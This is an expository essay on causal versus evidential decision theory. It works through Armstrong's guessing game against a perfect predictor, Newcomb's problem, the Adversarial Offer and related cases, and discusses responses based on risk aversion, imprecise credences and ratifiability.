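# Causal decision theory in a repeated guessing game against a perfect predictor

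## The game and the question it raises

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when she does not know what her acts will lead to. In most versions, she gives each possible outcome a utility (a number for how much she values it), weights each utility by a probability, and picks the act with the highest weighted sum, called its expected utility. These versions give the same advice about most choices. They disagree when somebody has predicted what the agent will do, because her act is then evidence of the prediction but does not cause it. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it would cause, so she ignores this evidence. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by the outcome she should expect on learning that she has performed it, so she takes the evidence into account.

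Stuart Armstrong proposed the guessing game in 2020 as a test case for causal decision theory (CDT). A player repeatedly guesses "zero" or "one" against a predictor who foresees each guess, and she may leave whenever she likes. Armstrong held that a player who follows CDT will keep guessing and losing forever. Defenders of the theory have answered that she would first reason her way to a stable state of mind, or toss a coin, or decline to play. Several of these answers concern different situations, so they do not necessarily contradict one another, and the rules do not specify which situation the player is in.

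### The rules, and three rounds of play

In each round the player guesses "zero", guesses "one", or leaves. If her guess matches the prediction, she loses 1 unit of utility and the game repeats. If it differs, she wins 3 units and the game ends. If she leaves, she gets 0 and the game ends.

| | Prediction is "zero" | Prediction is "one" |
|---|---|---|
| Guess "zero" | −1, play again | +3, game ends |
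| Guess "one" | +3, game ends | −1, play again |
| Leave | 0, game ends | 0, game ends |

The predictor's accuracy, *a*, is the probability that its prediction matches the player's actual guess. A perfect predictor has *a* = 1. The two cells worth +3 remain in the table, but a player facing a perfect predictor never gets either outcome.

Suppose the player opens with "zero". The predictor foresaw this, so her total falls to −1. In the second round she thinks the predictor will expect "zero" again, so she guesses "one", but the predictor foresaw that too, and her total falls to −2. In the third round she suspects the predictor expects her to switch back, so she repeats "one" and falls to −3. A win in the fourth round would only bring her total back to 0, and she cannot win against a perfect predictor. A player who guesses *n* times and then leaves finishes with −*n*, so the best available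 result is 0, which she gets by leaving at once. If she never leaves, her losses grow without limit.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020), a survey of decision-theoretic weaknesses that AI systems might have, describes a similar unwinnable game. The box that the predictor expects the player to pick contains −$1, and the other contains $3.

### Newcomb's problem and the two theories

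Armstrong wanted an example in which CDT does plainly worse than it does in Newcomb's problem, the case that first separated the two theories. Robert Nozick published that problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent may take an opaque box alone or take it with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Whatever the predictor did, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. Yet the opaque box nearly always holds the million when people take it alone and is nearly always empty when they take both.

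CDT and EDT turn this conflict into two formulas. Let the letter K stand for a state of the world that matters to the outcome and that the act does not influence; the states are mutually exclusive and between them cover every possibility. Let u(act, K) be the utility of performing the act in state K. Then:

causal value of an act = the sum, over all K, of P(K) × u(act, K)

evidential value of an act = the sum, over all K, of P(K given act) × u(act, K)

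Only the weights differ. P(K given act) is the probability of K and the act together, divided by the probability of the act, and it is undefined when the agent is certain that she will not perform the act. This weight can vary with the act even when the act has no causal influence on K. For example, when a coin's bias is unknown, one toss that lands heads is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, but does not cause it.

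The causal formula comes from David Lewis's version of the theory, set out in *Causal decision theory* (1981). Lewis took each K to be a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, drew the same distinction between causal and evidential value using a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. One values an act causally by setting it in the graph, recalculating everything downstream, and leaving the rest unchanged. One values it evidentially by updating the whole graph as if one had learned of the act. The prediction in Newcomb's problem is not downstream of the choice, so only the evidential calculation changes its probability.

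Yudkowsky and Soares gave their predictor an accuracy of 99%. If we measure utility in money, the evidential value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. The evidential value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. For the causal values, let *p* be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so taking both has the higher causal value regardless of *p* or the predictor's accuracy.

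The guessing game has two states: the prediction is "zero", or the prediction is "one". The player's credence, her degree of belief between 0 and 1, is *q* that the prediction is "zero" and 1 − *q* that it is "one". "The predictor is right this time" should not be used as a state, because once the prediction is in place, the player's own guess determines whether it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the states "right prediction" and "wrong prediction" for Newcomb's problem. In a payoff table built on them, neither choice is better in every column, although the problem is the same.

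A player who follows CDT can therefore be quite sure that *a* = 1 and still use the same *q* to value both guesses. Armstrong's argument depends on this. Since *q* and 1 − *q* cannot both be below one half, she always thinks at least one guess has an even or better chance of winning.

### What the new example was meant to add

Critics of CDT object that its followers leave Newcomb's problem poorer than other people. CDT's followers reply that the million was either already in the box or not, so taking both boxes got them all the money available, and that the problem merely rewards irrational people. Many philosophers accept this reply, so Armstrong looked for a case where the fault in CDT would be harder to deny.

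Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) explain in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that such a case needs an agent who loses voluntarily when she could have walked away and lost nothing. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet this requirement, because an agent who follows CDT can work out beforehand that the opaque box will be empty, and so would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. Earning less than a rival in a particular problem also counts for little against a theory, since one can always invent a problem that pays people simply for following the rival. That trick does not produce a general way to make an agent lose money when she could have left with what she had. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that if following CDT leads people to hand over money, somebody has a reason to set up the situation, so the theory's defenders can no longer dismiss it as a case nobody will ever meet. Their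 own example, the Adversarial Offer, is a one-round sale of boxes. In the guessing game the free exit is "leave", which on Armstrong's account the causal player turns down in every round.

Armstrong also had in mind Death in Damascus, which he thought was harder to grasp than it needed to be. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, adapted it from an old story, a version of which appears in a play by Somerset Maugham. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book, made up weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book correctly names the city he will be in. He can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. If he decides to stay, his decision is strong evidence that the book names Damascus, and so that he would do better to ride. The same problem arises if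 he decides to ride to Aleppo. Philosophers use the term decision instability for cases like this, where choosing either option is evidence that the other would have been better.

The man in Damascus has no safe third city to go to. If he dies, we can hardly say he chose to, and the case shows at most that CDT gives him no steady advice. In the guessing game, the player can leave, and the result is plainly better than what the guesser gets.

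It is more doubtful that the game is also simpler. Its rules take less time to state, but without "leave" and the repetition, the two remaining guesses have the structure of Death in Damascus, with a fine of 1 in place of death. A player who leans towards "zero" has evidence that the predictor foresaw "zero", and so has a reason to say "one". In the short argument, Armstrong takes *q* as given and does not address how it might change as the player notices which way she is leaning. Much of the later disagreement about the game comes from this omission.

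### Before, during or after the guess

CDT does not require the predictor to write down "zero" or "one" before the player speaks. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, observed that "predicted" need not mean "predicted in advance", since scientists credit a new theory with predicting phenomena that they have already observed. What matters in Newcomb's problem, he argued, is that the agent's choice has no effect on the prediction. Predicting in advance is one good way to ensure this, though perhaps not an infallible one (his footnote cites his paper on time travel). As long as the choice has no effect on the prediction, the predictor could make it at the same time as the choice or afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise note that their argument for taking both boxes under CDT uses the causal graph only to establish that act and prediction are causally independent.

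Armstrong allowed the same latitude in the guessing game. The predictor may even have already seen the guess, provided that the prediction does not draw on what the predictor saw. Without this proviso, a predictor could wait for the player to say "zero" and then write "zero" on the card. Her guess would then cause the prediction, so the content of the card would no longer be a state that her act does not influence. Each guess would cause a match and a loss of 1, so the causal value of guessing would be −1, and a player who follows CDT would leave immediately, as a follower of EDT would.

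This independence needs to hold only within a round. The predictor may well study the player's first two guesses before predicting the third. Those two guesses then help cause the third prediction, but the third guess still does not.

### Three kinds of loop and two ways out

People mean different things when they say that CDT traps the player in a loop. Armstrong meant it as a claim about her conduct over the whole game, that she guesses and pays 1 round after round and never chooses to leave.

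Endless reversal happens within a single round, before she guesses. She leans towards "zero", takes this as a sign that the predictor foresaw "zero", switches to "one", takes that as a sign that the predictor foresaw "one", and switches back. If she never settles, she never guesses, so she pays nothing and never reaches a second round. A player who does guess may go on to lose for ever, but she cannot also be stuck reversing in round one. The rules do not cover a player who never finishes deciding.

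A player may also alternate, guessing "zero" in one round, "one" in the next, then "zero" again, perhaps because she expects the predictor to repeat the last prediction. Against a perfect predictor, she loses exactly as much by alternating as she would with any other pattern of guesses. We also can't tell from the pattern whether she will leave. She might alternate for six rounds and leave with −6, or guess "one" every time and never leave.

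"Opting out" is also ambiguous. The player can opt out within a round, where leaving is one of three options and she compares its value of 0 with what she expects a guess to bring about, given her present credence *q*. Or she can decline the game before the predictor has made any prediction. She then compares 0 with her forecast of the whole game, including her own guesses, which she has to estimate much as an onlooker would. The same person can favor opting out in one comparison but not in the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a buyer who follows CDT and would pay in advance to avoid an offer that he could later refuse for free, even though the seller has already made her prediction. If the predictor has not yet made a prediction, what the player does now may also influence it, which gives a follower of CDT a causal reason to care what the predictor will conclude about her.

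## Why causal reasoning plays a single round, and whether that is a mistake

If one round is treated by itself, the player loses 1 if her guess matches the prediction, wins 3 if it does not, and plays no further round. If her credence that the prediction is "zero" is *q*, she loses with probability *q* by guessing "zero" and with probability 1 − *q* by guessing "one".

causal value of "zero" = *q* × (−1) + (1 − *q*) × 3 = 3 − 4*q*

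causal value of "one" = *q* × 3 + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = 4*q* − 1

These values add up to 2 for every *q*, so at least one of them is 1 or more. At *q* = 1/2, each guess is worth 1. If the player is 80% confident that the prediction is "zero", then "one" is worth 2.2 and "zero" is worth −0.2. Leaving is worth 0, so CDT never recommends it in a single round, whatever she believes about the prediction.

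EDT uses the accuracy *a* instead of *q*. Given that the player guesses, and supposing that the predictor is equally accurate about both guesses, she should expect a match with probability *a*:

evidential value of either guess = *a* × (−1) + (1 − *a*) × 3 = 3 − 4*a*

This is 0 when the predictor is right 75% of the time and negative when it is right more often. Against a perfect predictor it is −1, so a follower of EDT leaves.

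A player can reach both results from one consistent set of beliefs. Suppose she is certain that *a* = 1 and thinks she is equally likely to say "zero" or "one". Her credence *q* is then 1/2, and the guess "zero" has a causal value of +1 and an evidential value of −1.

### Other stakes

The argument also works for some payoffs other than 3 and 1. Suppose a win pays *w* and a match costs *l*. The causal values of the two guesses add up to *w* − *l*, and the better guess is worth at least half of that, so some guess always looks profitable if *w* is greater than *l*. The evidential value of a guess is (1 − *a*) × *w* − *a* × *l*, which is negative when *a* is greater than *w*/(*w* + *l*).

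| Win | Loss | Least causal value of the better guess | Guessing loses on average if accuracy exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4.50 | 90.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 66.7% |
| 1.10 | 1 | 0.05 | 52.4% |

A smaller prize makes guessing less tempting but lets a less accurate predictor profit from it. When the loss is larger than the win, CDT recommends guessing at only some credences. With a win of 1 and a loss of 3, a player at *q* = 1/2 values each guess at −1 and leaves. She guesses only if she is more than 75% confident of one of the two predictions.

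### The Adversarial Offer

The Adversarial Offer turns the same structure into a sale. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate. The buyer cares only about expected money, and he has no coin or other randomizing device whose result she cannot predict.

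The seller may also have predicted that he would decline, in which case both boxes hold $3. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow for this in their proof that CDT tells him to buy. Let *p*0 be the buyer's probability that she predicted "neither", *p*1 that she predicted B1, and *p*2 that she predicted B2. These add up to 1. B1 holds money if she predicted either B2 or neither, so its probability of being full is *p*0 + *p*2. For B2 it is *p*0 + *p*1. Then:

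(*p*0 + *p*2) + (*p*0 + *p*1) = 1 + *p*0

The two boxes' probabilities of being full add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. Buying that box has a causal value of at least 1/2 × $3 − $1, or $0.50, while declining is worth nothing. If the buyer suspects that the seller expected him to decline, *p*0 goes up and the boxes look even better. The guessing game would work the same way if the predictor could also predict "leave", because either guess would differ from that prediction and win.

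Yet whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of holding the $3, so he pays $1 for something worth $0.75 on average, and the seller gains the other $0.25. In the formulas for general stakes, a full box nets him $2 and an empty one loses him $1. The better purchase therefore looks worth at least $0.50, but his average result at 75% accuracy is 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25.

The buyer can work out this loss himself, but the 25% assumes that he buys the box, so a follower of CDT cannot use it to decide. Once he has paid, he treats his purchase as ordinary evidence and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, he knows in advance that he will regret the purchase. The seller can follow either theory and still want to make the offer, since to her his choice is an event she has predicted.

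The seller can profit with any accuracy above chance, not just 75%, if she sets the right prize. If the buyer is going to take one of the boxes, a random guess about which one is right half the time. Suppose her accuracy is 1/2 + ε, and she offers a prize of *X* dollars instead of $3. CDT recommends a purchase at every credence if half of *X* is more than the $1 price, so *X* must be above $2. She profits if (1/2 − ε) × *X* is less than $1, so *X* must be below $2/(1 − 2ε). Some prize meets both conditions whenever ε is greater than 0. At 51% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.04. A prize of $2.02 makes the better box look worth at least one cent more than its price, but the buyer loses about one cent per purchase on average.

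### A safe option refused

One can reject CDT's advice here and still accept it in Newcomb's problem. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend taking both boxes but deny that CDT is right in general. Their main counterexample has a safe option much like "leave".

In the Frustrater, an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope that contains $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes so as to frustrate her:

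| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The boxes hold $100 between them whatever the prediction, so their causal expected values add up to $100. At least one box therefore has a causal expected value of $50 or more, which exceeds the envelope's $40, and CDT recommends a box at every credence. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time and its errors divide evenly between the other two predictions, someone who takes a box should expect only 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50, or $7.50. Spencer and Wells hold that reason requires taking the envelope, assuming that the agent cannot randomise or that the predictor detects and punishes randomising.

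Spencer and Wells treat the Frustrater case differently from Newcomb's problem because of how much money is in the room when the agent chooses. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually choose in a room with more than $1,000,000, and people who take both usually choose in a room with $1,000. Spencer and Wells call this unequal environmental fortune, and think it explains the difference in wealth without any difference in wisdom. Everyone who faces the Frustrater chooses in a room with $140, although how the money is arranged still differs. The $100 in the boxes is usually split evenly for people who take the envelope, and is usually all in one box for people who take a box.

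The guessing game doesn't have even this difference. In every round, one guess is worth 3, the other is worth −1, and leaving is worth 0, no matter who is playing, so a player who guesses and loses cannot say that the player who left had better options. On this point the game is a stronger case against CDT than Newcomb's problem, as Armstrong hoped.

Leaving is also compatible with the main argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. That argument relies on causal dominance, the principle that you should not choose an option if another is better in every state that your act does not influence. In the guessing game, guessing "one" is better than leaving if the prediction is "zero" and worse if the prediction is "one", and the reverse holds for guessing "zero". Neither guess dominates leaving, so someone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes could leave the game without giving up the principle.

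Spencer and Wells explain the failure of CDT in these cases as a failure to guide the agent. On their view, a quantity makes an option rational only if the agent can know both that she will choose that option and that it maximises the quantity. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can be confident that she will take both boxes and that doing so has the higher causal value. A player in the guessing game cannot hold the corresponding two beliefs together about either guess, because of decision instability. The requirement is close to ratifiability, but Spencer and Wells do not treat ratifiable options as better in themselves.

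They also mention an everyday case that they believe has the same structure. A commuter can go home by highway A, by highway B or by ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, and because commuters think alike, whichever highway she picks is probably the crowded one. With those proportions, though, CDT often recommends the ferry as well. Suppose the ferry takes 60 minutes, the clear highway 55 and the crowded one 120. A highway then takes either 5 minutes less than the ferry or 60 minutes more, so if the commuter wants to keep her average journey short, CDT recommends the ferry unless she is more than 92% confident about which highway is clear. CDT would recommend a highway at every credence only if the clear highway saved more time than the crowded one added.

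Not everybody shares the intuition about the envelope. In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer acknowledges that many of the theory's defenders are suspicious of such intuitions, so he argues from a general principle about which decisions a rational agent would prefer to face. People who do share the intuition may find it hard to reconcile with their other views, as Borchert and Spencer show in *Newcomb, Frustrated* by combining the envelope problem with Newcomb's problem. In their version, the envelope holds $40, and the agent may take it free or pay $20 for it. One predictor distributes $200 between the boxes in the same way as in the original envelope problem. Another adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if it predicted that she would pay.

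Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should see no point in paying for an envelope whose contents are already settled, and someone who avoids the boxes in the Frustrater should also avoid them here. Together these views favor taking the envelope for free. With perfect predictors, however, the evidential values are $60 for paying, $40 for the free envelope and $0 for a box, so EDT recommends paying. Causally, the free envelope is worth $20 more than paying and at least $60 less than the better box. The free envelope therefore ranks second in both evidential and causal value, and Borchert and Spencer show that it does not rank first on any weighted average of the two. They also show that two recent theories, one of them Spencer's own, fail to recommend it. If they are right, a theory that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and leaving the guessing game cannot be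 a compromise between CDT and EDT.

### A player who dislikes risk

The envelope is also the only risk-free option in the Frustrater. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that people are drawn to it for this reason, and that a risk-averse follower of CDT can choose it.

Solomon uses Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility. The value of an option is the utility of its worst possible outcome plus each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by *r*(*p*). Here *p* is the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome, and *r* is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. His example is *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives a probability of 1/2 a weight of 1/4. The rule remains causal as long as the probabilities are those of states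 that the act does not influence.

Suppose that the agent facing the Frustrater has a credence of 0.5 that the predictor expected the envelope and 0.25 for each box. Box A then pays at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25:

risk-weighted value of A = 0 + 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

Box B has the same value, and the envelope is worth $40, so she takes the envelope. But if she is nearly sure that the predictor expected the envelope, each box almost certainly holds $50, and she takes a box. Solomon accepts that his rule permits the envelope but does not always require it. When he lets the agent keep revising her credences as she notices which way she is leaning, she ends up indifferent between the three options and about 85% confident that she will take the envelope.

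Nearly everyone agrees that a person may refuse to bet €100,000 on a coin toss, since losing the money would hurt her more than winning it would help. Philosophers disagree about whether she may also be cautious about utility itself, once she has counted all such effects. Solomon takes no side. If this further caution is rational, a causalist may take the envelope, and if it isn't, preferring the envelope is irrational too and the case is no evidence against CDT.

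In the guessing game the worst outcome of a guess is −1, and a win is 4 better than that. A guess that wins with probability *p* therefore has this value:

risk-weighted value = −1 + 4 × *r*(*p*)

Under Solomon's *r*(*p*) = *p*², a guess at *q* = 1/2 is worth −1 + 4 × 0.25 = 0, the same as leaving. At any other *q*, one of the guesses has a probability of winning above 1/2 and is worth more than 0, so this degree of caution never makes the player prefer leaving. With the more cautious *r*(*p*) = *p*³, a guess at *q* = 1/2 is worth −0.5, and she leaves whenever *q* is between about 0.37 and 0.63. If she is 80% confident of the prediction, the better guess is worth about 1.05, so she plays.

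A player who leaves on these grounds would leave however accurate the predictor was, because the accuracy *a* does not appear in the calculation. She would also refuse a bet on a fair coin that won her 3 or lost her 1, even though no one has predicted anything and the odds really are in her favor. Critics of CDT think she should refuse the predictor's bet but accept the coin bet.

Raising the prize can also overcome the player's caution. A perfect predictor never pays out, so promising 10 instead of 3 costs nothing. Each guess at *q* = 1/2 is then worth −1 + 11 × 0.25, or 1.75, under *r*(*p*) = *p*², and the player guesses at every credence. The seller in the Adversarial Offer has less room to raise the prize because she sometimes pays it. To attract a buyer with *r*(*p*) = *p*² who thinks each box is 50% likely to be full, she must offer more than $4, which would lose her money at 75% accuracy.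 At 90% accuracy, she could offer $5 and still gain $0.50 per sale on average.

Raising the stakes also causes trouble for Solomon's diagnosis of the Frustrater. Borchert and Spencer describe a version in which the boxes hold $200 between them and the envelope still holds $40. They think the case for the envelope is just as strong in this version, because the predictor frustrates people who take a box as thoroughly as before. But an agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*² now values at least one box at 50 or more, whatever her credences, and never takes the envelope. Borchert and Spencer raised the example against a different theory, but if their intuition about it is right, risk aversion cannot be the whole reason for preferring the envelope in the original case.

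### A player with a range of credences

All these calculations begin with a definite *q*, and the player may have no good basis for one. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, illustrates the difficulty with an example of Scott Sturgeon's. A box contains three blue balls, one of which has a red spot, and an unknown assortment of other balls. If you draw a ball, your credence that it has a red spot, given that it is blue, should be 1/3, but no number seems right for your unconditional credence that it has a red spot. A player who has studied the predictor's record may be in the same position. She knows how likely a match is given her guess, but she can't tell from the record how likely the prediction is to be "zero".

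Without a definite *q*, the formula for causal value produces no number and CDT recommends nothing. Borchert concludes that the Frustrater does not show CDT to be wrong, and suggests the same of the Adversarial Offer. If someone loses money after forming a precise credence that her evidence does not support, Borchert blames the credence and not the decision theory.

Borchert rejects the reply that the value of *q* doesn't matter because some guess is better than leaving at every *q*. He thinks it relies on a false principle, which he calls Bad Dominance. If option A pays $10 for certain, B pays $11 in one state and nothing in the other, and C does the reverse, then some option is better than A in each state. But a person who doesn't know which state she is in should still take the $10. Similarly, some guess is better than leaving at every *q*, but which guess that is depends on *q*. The comparison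 requires the player to refuse to average over the values of *q* that she considers possible, since any average would give her a single *q*, and with it a guess worth at least 1.

She still needs some rule for choosing. One that Isaac Levi proposed, E-admissibility, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one credence in her range. Leaving never does, so the rule forbids it. Another rule, Γ-maximin, tells her to find the lowest causal value that each option has anywhere in her range and to choose the option whose lowest value is highest. If her range for *q* runs from *L* up to *H*, the results are:

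lowest value of "zero" = 3 − 4*H*

lowest value of "one" = 4*L* − 1

lowest value of leaving = 0

She prefers to leave if *H* is above 3/4 and *L* is below 1/4. With a range from 0.3 to 0.7, each guess is worth at least 0.2, so she plays. With a range from 0.1 to 0.9, each guess could be worth as little as −0.6, so she leaves.

The range might come from uncertainty about her own behavior. Suppose she knows *a*, expects to guess, and refuses to assign any probability to which guess it will be. Her range then runs between *a*, which *q* would be if she were certain to say "zero", and 1 − *a*, which it would be if she were certain to say "one". If *a* is at least 1/2, the lowest value of either guess is 3 − 4*a*, which is also its evidential value. So she leaves when the predictor is more than 75% accurate, as a follower of EDT would. They still agree if the prize is larger, because both thresholds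 move together. Against a perfect predictor, her range runs from 0 to 1 and each guess has a lowest value of −1, so she will not play for any prize.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this way of revising CDT for their buyer. The buyer considers two probability assignments, one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is probably empty. He judges each box by the assignment that is worse for it, and so buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is worth $1,000 more under every assignment. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the two purchases are roughly complementary bets, in that one wins where the other loses. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept one bet from such a pair. An agent with a single *q* will accept one when the terms are good, and the seller exploits this. Seamus Bradley argues that an agent with a range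 of credences need not accept either.

The rule has its own drawbacks. Borchert notes that Γ-maximin can lead a person to turn down new information, which many find objectionable. It also makes the player's choice depend on how wide a range she starts with, so it permits her to leave only if her evidence about the prediction is poor enough to justify a wide range. Still, it responds to the predictor's accuracy, which risk aversion does not, and it preserves the dominance argument for taking both boxes.

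### Irrelevant, or an acceptable loss

A follower of CDT who does not want to revise the theory may say that it was not designed for predictors like these. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to objecting when someone tests a car underwater, and admit that there is little to say in reply. But they expect few decision theorists to find this defense attractive, because their scenario closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show what is distinctive about CDT. They add that if CDT does not apply to predictable agents, such as an artificial agent whose behavior is determined by a computer program, we would still want a theory that does.

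A defender of CDT may instead accept that the theory applies and deny that the loss counts against it. She has a fairly good argument for this in the Adversarial Offer. The $0.25 is an expected loss, calculated from the probability that a box is full given that the buyer takes it. CDT and EDT disagree about whether to choose by such probabilities, and by the causal calculation the buyer made a good purchase. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognise this difficulty and say that a guaranteed loss is arguably more convincing for this reason. An arrangement that guarantees a loss to someone who accepts its bets is called a Dutch book. The Adversarial Offer becomes one if the seller's predictions are perfect, and so does a round of the guessing game when *a* = 1. The player who guesses then loses 1 for certain, as both theories agree.

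A player who follows CDT can still question whether a Dutch book proves anything about rationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that CDT is a version of expected utility maximisation, and that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are themselves Dutch book arguments. They concede that a person might accept expected utility on other grounds, but they find it odd to accept Dutch book arguments for expected utility and reject them when they count against CDT. The player also cannot blame her loss on a conflict between choices made at different times, a common defense when an agent loses over a series of decisions, because a single round contains only one decision. She can still say that the other guess would have won 3, that she had no way of knowing which guess it was, and that she chose as well as her credences allowed. All of this is true, but she also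 knew that whichever guess she made would lose, and that she would lose nothing by leaving.

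## Deliberation within a round: endless reversal or equilibrium

A player who notices which way she is leaning has evidence about what a reliable predictor foresaw. If she considers this evidence before she guesses, *q* changes while she deliberates, and CDT may then rank a different guess first.

### The reversal, step by step

Suppose the predictor is perfect and the player begins 90% confident that the prediction is "zero". Saying "one" is then worth 2.6 and saying "zero" is worth −0.6, so she prepares to say "one".

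She now reasons that if she is about to say "one", the prediction must be "one", so her credence *q* falls from 0.9 to 0. Saying "zero" is then worth 3 and saying "one" is worth −1, so she prepares to say "zero". But then the prediction must be "zero", so *q* rises to 1 and saying "one" is worth 3. Her preference reverses each time she repeats this reasoning.

Leaving never comes first at any point in this reasoning, so a player who keeps reversing needs some other reason to leave.

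One commenter under Armstrong's post thought there was such a reason. According to the commenter, the player sees that each estimate of the prediction overturns itself, concludes that her forecast is undefined, and walks away to avoid wasting effort. The commenter blamed her picture of the world, not CDT. The same problem arises with no stakes if we ask someone to name the opposite of what a perfect predictor expects them to name. They can't do it, whatever their decision theory, and the commenter claimed that they couldn't even give probabilities.

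Others replied that CDT does not work like this. The guess does not cause the prediction, so a follower of CDT does not revise her forecast for each guess she considers. One added that a procedure that kept revising itself this way might never become stable. Another held that the player's picture of the world is accurate but that CDT makes bad use of it, since she would do better if she wrongly believed that her guess caused the prediction.

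The commenter's test shows less than it seems to, because a person can consistently assign probabilities even though nobody can name the opposite of what a perfect predictor expects them to name. If she thinks she is equally likely to say either word, she should think the two predictions equally likely, so she has no reason to revise them. An undefined forecast also doesn't favour leaving by itself. If she only wants to save effort, she can blurt out a guess as quickly as she can leave. To have a reason to leave, she would need a rule for acting without a definite *q*, such as Γ-maximin, and ordinary CDT does not include one.

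The commenter later conceded that Armstrong's example works against conventional CDT, but maintained that it fails against a better version, in which the agent reasons until her beliefs are stable before acting. That version comes from James Joyce, a philosopher who has defended CDT for decades.

### Whether CDT lets the player revise her forecast

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) responds to a counterexample by Andy Egan called Murder Lesion. You are aiming a gun at a despot and care only about the good of your country. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30, and holding fire is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people more inclined to shoot and also makes them miss. If your credence that you have the lesion is 0.2, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so CDT seems to recommend it. But finding yourself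 ready to shoot is evidence that you have the lesion, and Egan says most people think you should hold fire.

Joyce answers that Egan applied CDT too early. He compares the gunman to a blackjack player who works out her odds without looking at her own face-down card, though she is allowed to look. Her arithmetic may be correct, but she would be foolish to bet on it. Joyce therefore separates two principles. At any moment, an agent should evaluate her acts using her present credences. She should act on those evaluations only if her credences take into account all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause, a requirement he calls Full Information. The fact that shooting currently looks best to the gunman is evidence of this kind, because it raises the probability that he will shoot and therefore the probability that he has the lesion.

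On this account, each side in the exchange under Armstrong's post was partly right. CDT does not calculate the value of "one" from the probability that the prediction is "one" given that the player says it. But *q* is supposed to reflect her evidence, including what she knows about her own leanings. Joyce thinks people overlook this because they learned CDT from Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better whatever the agent's credences are.

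According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so a person who is still deciding has no degree of belief about what she will do. If Levi is right, the player's leaning cannot change *q*, and the reversal never starts. Joyce thinks that a deliberating agent may assign probabilities to her own acts, even if we can't measure them by offering her bets. A bet on what she will do may change what she does, much as a thermometer may change the temperature of the liquid it measures.

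### No option is ratifiable

One way to deal with unstable choices is to rule them out. An option is ratifiable if it still ranks best once the agent is certain of choosing it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to improve EDT, and in the 1980s Paul Weirich and William Harper adapted it to causal expected utility. In the causal version, we suppose that the agent has settled on an option, give her the credences she would then have, and recalculate the causal value of all her options. For a perfect predictor, the results are:

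| Option she is sure of | Value of "zero" | Value of "one" | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zero" (*q* = 1) | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| "One" (*q* = 0) | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Leaving (*q* unknown) | 3 − 4*q* | 4*q* − 1 | 0 |

Once she is sure of either guess, the other guess ranks best, so neither guess is ratifiable. Leaving is not ratifiable either, because even when she is sure of leaving, some guess is worth at least 1 whatever her credence about the prediction. If the rules let the predictor foresee "leave" too, she would value both guesses at 3 when sure of leaving. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the same in the Adversarial Offer, where buying B1, buying B2 and declining are all unratifiable.

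So if rationality required a ratifiable choice, nothing the player could do would be rational unless she could leave her guess to chance. Joyce rejects the requirement. He cites an example by Anil Gupta in which a person may smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or not smoke. People inclined to choose either cigars or cigarettes would do slightly better with the other and much worse by not smoking. People inclined not to smoke would do slightly worse by smoking. Abstaining is therefore the only ratifiable option, but Joyce thinks that someone with a strong urge to smoke would be crazy to abstain for that reason, since she is nearly sure that it would go very badly for her.

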